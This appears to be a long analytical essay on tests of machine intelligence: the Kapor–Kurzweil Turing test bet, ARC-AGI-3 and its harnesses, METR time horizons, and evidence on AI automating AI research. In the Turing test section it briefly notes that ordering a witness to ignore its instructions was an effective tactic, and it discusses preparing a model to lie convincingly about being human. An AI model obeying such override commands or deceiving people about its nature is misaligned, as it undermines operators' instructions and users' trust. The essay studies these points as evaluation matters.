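A growth curve can show that computers are getting faster, but finding out whether any of them is intelligent requires a test. In 2002, Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Unlike most claims about machine intelligence, the bet has a deadline and written rules. Researchers have since built many other tests, including tests of learning, mathematics and software engineering, and in 2026 an AI system reached the top of two of the hardest.

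### The bet with Kapor

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 in *Bet 1*, which the Long Now Foundation administers. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules of the bet. Kurzweil and Kapor together choose a third person with a middle position, and the three form the committee that runs the test. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, so a single trial includes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life stories. Judges and foils must be humans without machine-enhanced intelligence, so a judge presumably couldn't ask a chatbot which candidate was the computer.

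To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

Even a machine that judges couldn't tell from a human would often fail the ranking condition. If the judges ranked all four candidates at random, the machine would have only a 9 in 16 chance, or 56%, of meeting the condition in each trial, and so would a human in its place. Kurzweil's rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. In a three-trial session, this machine would have a 92% chance of success if it had to pass at least one trial, 59% if it had to pass at least two, and 18% if it had to pass all three. The committee can still set the number, and should do so before anyone knows the results.

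Any committee member may call for an early session, though the foundation doesn't have to run more than two before the final one in 2029. The bet was still undecided in April 2026.

### Five minutes or two hours

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a much shorter version with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Someone guessing at random would choose the AI half the time.

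Jones and Bergen gave some of the language models a "persona", instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| AI system | Students who took it for the human | Prolific participants who did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
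| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual human. Careless interrogators can't explain this, because carelessness would push the score towards 50%, and GPT-4.5 scored well above that in both groups.

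But the result doesn't decide the bet. The interrogators were not experts, and the median game had only eight messages. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Posing as a shy teenager who types four words at a time works well in that kind of conversation, but it would be hard to keep up for two hours. A judge would also have time to try the tactics that worked best in the experiment, which were saying something bizarre and ordering the witness to ignore its instructions. Kapor's statement for the bet, *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), requires a computer to communicate at least as competently as a person. Jones and Bergen suggested using longer tests and expert judges next.

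Kurzweil has been strict about this too. In 2014 a contest's organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed victory, but he found the program lacking and posted a transcript. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expects a long period of dubious claims before a program genuinely passes.

If a computer passes in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the test he chose, but the pass would be much weaker evidence for his prediction of a Singularity in 2045. A Turing test can't detect greater-than-human intelligence, because a machine that showed it would be recognized as a machine. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, one of the best reasons for thinking a witness was human was that it didn't know something.

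The observer from the worked example gives the Singularity a 20% chance of coming by 2035. Suppose she thinks a pass by 2029 has a 90% chance if the Singularity does come by 2035, an 80% chance if it comes between 2036 and 2060, and a 60% chance if it comes later or never. A pass would raise her 20% only to 24%, while a failure would lower it to 8%. But a failure might only mean that nobody had prepared a model for the test. Companies generally train their assistants to admit that they are AI, so someone would have to prepare a model to lie well for two hours, and there isn't much money in doing that.

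### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. It can separate better systems from worse ones only while some still fail, and developers who know what it rewards can train for it. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, observed that durable benchmarks had become hard to create because AI systems kept matching people on new ones much sooner than expected.

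ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, went from almost unsolved to almost solved within 2026. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% earlier in the year, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

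The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
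| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had not. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so the fair comparison still shows an eightfold gain.

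OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, while Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The complaint has some force, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a test that discards a model's reasoning between moves partly tests note-taking. But ARC Prize needs identical conditions to compare models from different companies, and it believes a future AGI should cope with them. The Standard score better indicates how fast models are improving, while the adapter score shows how little room for improvement the benchmark has left.

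ARC Prize had also predicted that people would remain more efficient, needing fewer actions than the models. Using the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had been wrong for this kind of model, which makes the result more useful than a score alone. OpenAI also announced a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, so that benchmark also has almost no room left to show improvement.

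### Has AGI arrived?

ARC Prize wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not changed its standard. But this also means that no score on ARC-AGI-3 could have shown that AGI had arrived.

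Other people debated whether Astra was AGI. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September 2026 that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, disputed that it was. Much of the argument is about the definition of AGI. Machines reached human level on a test of five minutes' conversation in 2025. Kurzweil's later standard is expertise in thousands of fields, and Astra may be close to that in subjects with checkable answers but well short in others. If AGI has to do every job more cheaply than a person, as in one of the survey questions to AI researchers, it plainly hasn't arrived.

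Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would be weak evidence about the Singularity. Vinge's superhuman intelligence would surely learn an unfamiliar game in a few moves, but a bright child would too. Good's argument depends on a machine that can design better machines, and a series of short puzzles doesn't test that ability. ARC Prize is now considering how to evaluate self-improvement and open-ended innovation, and such tests would come much closer to measuring it.

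### Measuring machines in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, uses a scale with no obvious maximum. The group measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called the system's 50% time horizon. The hours refer to human working time, so a system with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task much sooner.

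*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI engineering, and 13 models from 2019 to 2025. The people METR timed knew the field but had no special knowledge of the particular task. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

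P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon about four hours. A ratio of four corresponds to β = 1, which would give 95% success on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% on tasks of about ten minutes, if the curve still holds that far from the 50% point.

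METR first found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. After revising its tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates have been around four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, warns that multiplying the horizon by the same factor isn't always equally difficult. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

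The figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggest that models improved faster beyond this easy stretch than within it. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, mostly within the easy stretch, doubling every 6.3 months. It then reached 12 hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 3.4 months, even though the tasks had become harder to move through.

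That last value is very uncertain. To find where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest. METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, almost four doublings. People had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so METR had to estimate how long the rest would take them. For these reasons, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautioned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had.

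METR has since added longer tasks, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Astra and similar models now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the new tasks as estimates, so the longer scale isn't necessarily more accurate.

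### From two days to a year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or almost seven doublings. Seven doublings take 28 months at four months each, or 49 months at seven months each. The table counts from May 2026, when METR published the 16-hour figure, and uses the curve with β = 1 for the stricter success rates.

| Success rate on year-long tasks | Four months per doubling | Seven months per doubling |
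|---|---|---|
| 50% | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| 80% | May 2029 | August 2031 |
| 95% | February 2030 | November 2032 |

With a starting point of 40 hours in November 2026 and a doubling every 3.6 months, the date for the 50% level is instead the summer of 2028. All these dates fall well before 2036, so the extrapolation will be proved right or wrong by then.

Several things could slow this trend. Much of the recent speed-up comes from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for correct answers, and companies can't keep raising the share of computing they devote to it. The method also works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check whether a new research direction is a good one, and year-long projects involve many such decisions. Funding for ever larger training runs might run out, or governments might restrict them. The trend could also speed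 up if AI systems begin to do much of the research that improves them.

METR may become unable to measure the trend before the trend ends. To time a year-long task properly, it would have to employ several skilled people for a year each, and by the time they finished, the length of task that models can complete would have doubled another two or three times. METR could estimate the times instead, but then a wrong estimate of how long people take would look just like a change in the models' abilities.

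Success at this level would be stronger evidence about the Singularity than passing the Turing test, because the tasks include some of the engineering that Good's machine would have to do. The tasks would still involve an amount of work that humans could do and follow. A system that did a year of engineering overnight would fit Vinge's "weak" (merely faster) superhumanity, but the horizon doesn't record how long the machine takes, so anyone using it to date the Singularity would also need that figure.

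### The sceptics' case

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called 50% a low bar. He complained that METR had no figures for 95% or 99%, and that its tasks covered software rather than general intelligence. He also thinks much of the recent improvement comes from tools such as code interpreters, which run and check programs, rather than from larger language models.

His point about reliability matters to anyone who wants to hand over a job, but it affects the date less. Under the table's assumptions, requiring 95% success instead of 50% adds 17 to 30 months. The point about tools matters to people who want to know whether language models alone can reach AGI, but it makes no difference to the Singularity whether the machine is a pure language model or a mixture.

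Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace people at work. He says METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and gave the models tasks that a computer can score, that involve nobody else, and in which mistakes are seldom penalized. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real ones.

Researchers can now check benchmark-based estimates against records from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compared such estimates with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows a project can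 work up to ten times faster than the capable outsiders whose work METR measures, but much of it remains unexplained.

If the gap stays at 33-fold, it delays the forecast by about five doublings, or 20 to 35 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case no fixed delay would correct the forecast. The evidence is mixed. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Because the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, the length of task they could handle at those success rates had more than doubled in seven months. Progress in real work was therefore at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam's slower growth is at the 80% success level, where ambiguous instructions and broken tools probably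 matter more. OpenAI's figures also depend on its own estimates of task length and success, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

AI models are still weak at judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised by the results on open-ended work and wanted far more research of this type.

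Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, has a more basic objection. In a September 2026 article in the French magazine Alliancy, he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a machine needs an internal model of how the world works and can't get one from text alone. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 partly answers this objection, because Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and used them to plan. But those games are much simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen. A robot that could work safely in kitchens it had never seen would answer LeCun better than another perfect score on a screen-based test.

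The sceptics can fairly say that benchmarks exaggerate what AI systems can do at work. They have been less successful at predicting where progress would stop, and even some people who expected fast progress have underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she forecast in January that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March she thought this much too conservative, and the horizon reported in November, a working week, matches her upper figure. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact numbers literally, but a forecaster who underestimates progress should probably bring forward her dates for later milestones.

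### Tests with room left

A useful test for the next decade should be one that present systems mostly fail. Its conditions should be fixed beforehand, including the harness, the budget and the result that would count against an early date for the Singularity. The following tests look most promising by that standard.

| Test | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| The Kapor and Kurzweil bet | Decides whether Kurzweil's 2029 date passed his own test | Useful only if the machine failed in 2029 and someone repeats the test |
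| METR's long tasks, with timed human work and 80% or 95% success | Could show whether the horizon is near a working year | Probably too expensive to extend with real human times |
| Research decisions that experts judge without knowing who made them | Could show whether models have begun to match competent researchers | Could show whether they regularly beat the best ones |
| Physical work in unfamiliar places | Could show whether robots are catching up with software | Tests abilities that a program on a screen can do without |
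| Unsolved problems whose answers people can check | Progress may reflect well-chosen problems more than general ability | Could reveal abilities beyond any human expert's |

Tests in which researchers judge models' research decisions deserve the most attention before 2031. Each year, METR's researchers could ask models and human colleagues to propose new evaluations, mix the proposals together, and record how often they use each kind. Models now produce almost no useful proposals, and developers can't easily train them for this test by checking answers automatically. If models can complete year-long programming tasks in 2031 but still propose nothing useful, that would be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion by 2035. If researchers prefer the models' proposals to their own, people who expect the Singularity to come late would need to identify a new obstacle.

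By 2036, finding people who can grade the machines' answers may be the harder problem. An unsolved mathematical problem avoids this when a computer can check the proof line by line, even if no mathematician could have found it. Researchers could also measure how long experts take to understand a machine's correct proof. A proof that takes them a week to follow is impressive, but if the best experts still couldn't explain why it worked after years of study, it would be closer to what Vinge meant by progress that people can't understand.

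## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most direct way to look for Good's intelligence explosion is to measure how much AI contributes to AI research and whether each round of improvement comes sooner than the last. A model that proves hard theorems might be able to improve its own design, but its math score doesn't show whether anyone has used it to do so. The evidence has to come mostly from inside a few companies, which have only recently begun to publish it.

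Some of the people who run those companies say the Singularity has arrived. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that they mean the moment when machines "begin accelerating their own evolution". This is much narrower than Vinge's idea and much easier to achieve. If AI made researchers 10% faster and the effect stopped there, machines would be accelerating their own evolution, but progress would be only 10% faster. An explosion also requires AI's contribution to grow fast enough from one generation to the next.

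### A model with one number

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, and measure their capability, C, by how much research they can do in a year. Doubling C then doubles the research input. If that makes C grow 2^r times as fast, the equation is

dC/dt = kC^r

Here k is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the number of times the speed of progress doubles when research input doubles. Two opposing effects determine r. More research produces more improvements, but researchers also use up the easy ones.

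Each doubling of C has to add twice as much as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 adds 1, for example, and going from 2 to 4 adds 2. But after each doubling, the improved systems make progress 2^r times as fast, so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes a year and r = 1.2, each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the second takes about ten months and the third about nine. Infinitely many doublings then take about 7.7 years in total, at which point capability in the model becomes infinite. In the series Yudkowsky gave the Extropians, each doubling took half as long as the one before, which corresponds to r = 2. If r = 1, every doubling takes a year. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes about six and a half years.

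| Years since AI took over the research | Capability if r = 0.7 | If r = 1 | If r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 13 | 32 | 183 |
| 7 | 25 | 128 | About 137,000 |

After two years, an index with an error of 15% either way could not distinguish the three cases, but after five years the differences would be obvious. Those years are counted from when AI does nearly all the research, which it does not do yet. If that happens in 2029, the two-year mark will fall in 2031 and the five-year mark in 2034.

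Until then, people and their growing stock of computers supply much of the research input, so fast progress can't by itself show that r is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) studies a similar model and finds that a system can start to amplify itself before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. In the simplest version of that model, more productive research speeds up progress without moving the system across the threshold for self-amplification, just as raising k does here. When several companies share their improvements, the whole industry can cross the threshold even if no single company does, so measurements from one laboratory could miss it.

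### Chips, experiments and waiting

In the model, research needs only researchers. In practice, some steps are much harder to speed up than others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as its AI, Claude, produced more code. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this rule, if a share p of the work takes no time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1/(1 − p).

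| Share of the work that takes no time | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |

Most of the speed-up from automating research comes from the last few per cent of the work, and it could be very large. A laboratory could automate a quarter of its research with barely any change in pace.

Experiments are probably the hardest part of AI development to speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% to experiments. Even with a thousand times as many ideas, researchers would still have to wait for chips to test them. How much this matters depends on whether good judgement can replace experiments. Two of the paper's nine authors had earlier tried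 to measure that from changes in the prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability is the computing used for training, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms, A. If T stays at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. They cite evidence that real algorithmic progress has also depended on scale, but less strongly. They add that researchers may have found algorithms that depend on scale mainly because they expected bigger computers. In that case, researchers could look for a different kind if computers stopped growing.

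AI is also likely to improve only some parts of the process. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, then stops falling until AI can help with the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In its first year, it might look to outsiders like the start of an explosion.

Finally, each generation takes time to train. With r = 1.2, the twentieth doubling would have to take less than a month. If training took at least three months, the model would no longer produce the 7.7-year date, according to a condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* by the philosopher Toby Ord. But each generation could still bring a bigger jump than the last, which would be enough to fit most people's idea of a Singularity.

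### What the companies report

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, they write, but automating that work could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. Those copies would then help build better AI systems.

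The researchers think this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate. A thousandfold increase in labour is about ten doublings, but if the supply of chips stayed the same, each worker would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos*, the paper discusses limits on computing, data and training time, and calls its evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. The paper does not claim that an explosion is inevitable or has already happened.

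The main evidence that AI is doing more of the work of developing AI comes from the companies' own figures. The oldest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of the code accepted into the company's software in May 2026, up from less than 10% in early 2025.

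Companies can count the share of their code that AI writes, but it is a poor measure of research because a thousand routine lines count for more than the ten that contain the new idea. For decades, programs called compilers have written nearly all the machine code that computers run, and nobody took that as a sign of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic has also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but progress is very unlikely to have increased by the same factor.

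A more relevant measure is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does with only high-level human supervision. According to GovAI's summary, the figure was 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

If the index followed a simple S-curve through those two points, it would reach about 92% in January 2027. Two points are far too few for a forecast, and the last tasks are presumably the hardest, but the calculation shows how quickly a percentage can approach its maximum. By 2031 the index may be near that maximum, or it may have stalled well below it because people still choose what to study. In either case, the index can't be used to measure how fast capability is growing.

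In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That seems about right for an intern, but an intelligence explosion needs a system that can do more of the directing and priority-setting itself.

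OpenAI has also reported a large increase in how much its researchers use AI. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) read a company chart as showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the steepest part began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI had said that the share of its research computing devoted to writing code with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures measure the resources used for research rather than its results. Spending this much suggests that the company finds AI useful, but it may also be spending heavily to find out whether it is.

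Research output has changed less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical and safety report released with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which would mean doing in one year what used to take two. This is compatible with the 26% figure, because by Amdahl's law, removing 26% of the work entirely would speed up the whole by at most 1.35 times, unless Claude also helped people with the other 74%. If the index rose much higher without any acceleration, believers in an intelligence explosion would find that harder to explain.

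### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how far AI research is from sustaining its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of capability.

This calculation assumes, based on earlier studies, that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so each doubling of research effort has come with about one doubling of efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, so each point must make research about 15% more productive.

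One estimate of the real figure compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview thought it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. By this estimate, the loop has about three-fifths of the strength it needs.

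According to the paper, even 9% is very likely too high. The figure relies on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which can be badly wrong. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4% a point. Faster engineers also speed up only the engineering part of research.

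However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the gain went from twofold to fourfold within the last 4.5 ECI points, those points would already meet the threshold. The authors say that the loop appears to be strengthening and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The newest model's contribution is what matters now, and Anthropic could estimate it by giving that model to some teams and its predecessor to others. In the authors' example, the one-point step from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would need to have made Anthropic's research 15% more productive to meet the threshold.

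The 15% threshold could also change, because it is based on figures for efficiency and research inputs from around 2024. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in AI coding suggests that inputs are now growing much faster. If efficiency hasn't kept up, each doubling of effort produces a smaller gain than it used to, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more pessimistic and thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a gap of that size if AI has made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025, which is plausible. Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he thinks AI progress has not sped up. He also argues that companies may need better AI and exponentially more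 resources just to maintain the present pace.

METR's time horizons have been doubling faster since 2024 than they did before, which is some evidence against Naam's view. It is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning and extra computing power could explain the change without any help from automated AI researchers. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

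### Can AI do the research by itself?

Outsiders can't run Anthropic's index, but they can give AI systems research problems and examine the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

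Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge an answer to their own question more harshly when someone else provides it. But METR's attempt to have models design new evaluations showed the same pattern. Models are better at carrying out a plan than at judging whether it was worthwhile.

METR has also tested models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though it stressed how uncertain this was. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the already highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each. That would have been enough to pay people for about four percentage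 points of improvement, but the models made only small contributions.

Starting from record number 78 is a hard test, because contestants had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The agents can contribute to advanced research on their own, but so far they pick the low-hanging fruit. An owner who buys the robot quickly gets a pile of apples, but the pile then grows much more slowly. If AI research is like this, companies will report impressive gains each time they use a new model on an old problem, without getting any closer to an intelligence explosion.

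Anthropic's evidence on judgement is more encouraging for believers. The company compared the decisions that researchers and Claude made in AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside AI companies. That is true, but Anthropic also decides which of its inside evidence to publish. I would put more weight on the 64% if outsiders had chosen the decisions and judged the outcomes.

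Some abilities that help with AI research, such as making programs run faster, may not help much elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider a self-sustaining acceleration in such "narrow" abilities more likely in the near term than a "broad" one, in which AI also gets rapidly better at messier work. A narrow acceleration might solve old problems in mathematics while changing most office work very little. It would not in itself produce the machine Good described, which had to surpass people in every intellectual activity. But a narrow system might also discover how to learn from very few examples, and then the broad abilities could follow quickly.

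### What to look for by 2031

Forecasters disagree about how soon any of this will happen. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the study's, because a system might be able to build its successor but do so no faster than people would.

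*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that new data may not settle the argument, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works and can read the same figures differently. Someone who thinks experiments are the bottleneck will take 80% automation as a sign that only the slow part remains, while someone who thinks labour is the bottleneck will take it as four-fifths of the way to an intelligence explosion.

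Measuring the pace of progress as well as who does the work would avoid this problem. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A cheap alternative to an experiment would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. GovAI's summary proposes that governments require companies to report similar figures, and that auditors work inside the companies.

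| Reading by 2031 | Favours an explosion | Favours steady progress |
|---|---|---|
| Time between equal gains in capability, with staff and computing growing no faster than before | Gets shorter over at least five gains in a row | Stays the same or gets longer |
| Extra research productivity from one more ECI point, measured in an experiment | Above the threshold (now about 15%) and rising | Below it, or falling as the easy improvements run out |
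| Progress at a company whose computing has stopped growing | Continues at nearly the old pace | Slows sharply |
| Choice of research directions | AI makes most of the choices, and experts who don't know the source prefer them | People choose and AI carries out the work |
| AI's contributions to new models | Include methods that change how models learn | Consist mainly of making existing methods cheaper |

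The first row requires several gains because one short interval could be a temporary speedup. If r = 1.2, the sixth doubling takes half as long as the first, and that difference should be visible even in rough data.

The third row is the clearest test, because self-sustaining acceleration means acceleration without any growth in staff or computing from outside the loop. Companies don't want to run this test deliberately, but circumstances may force them to. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If a shortage of power or money held a leading company's computing flat for two years and its models kept improving as fast as before, Naam would struggle to explain it.

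By contrast, high automation alone is fairly weak evidence about the date, because a company could hand over all its research to AI by 2031 and still need to triple its computing every year to keep up the same pace. Suppose the observer from the worked example sees a 95% chance that AI will lead 90% of research at some major laboratory by 2031 if the Singularity comes by 2035, a 60% chance if it comes between 2036 and 2060, and a 30% chance if it comes later or never. Seeing this level of automation would raise her probability of the early date from 20% to 35%, whereas seeing AI systems design their own successors at shorter and shorter intervals would raise it to 62%.

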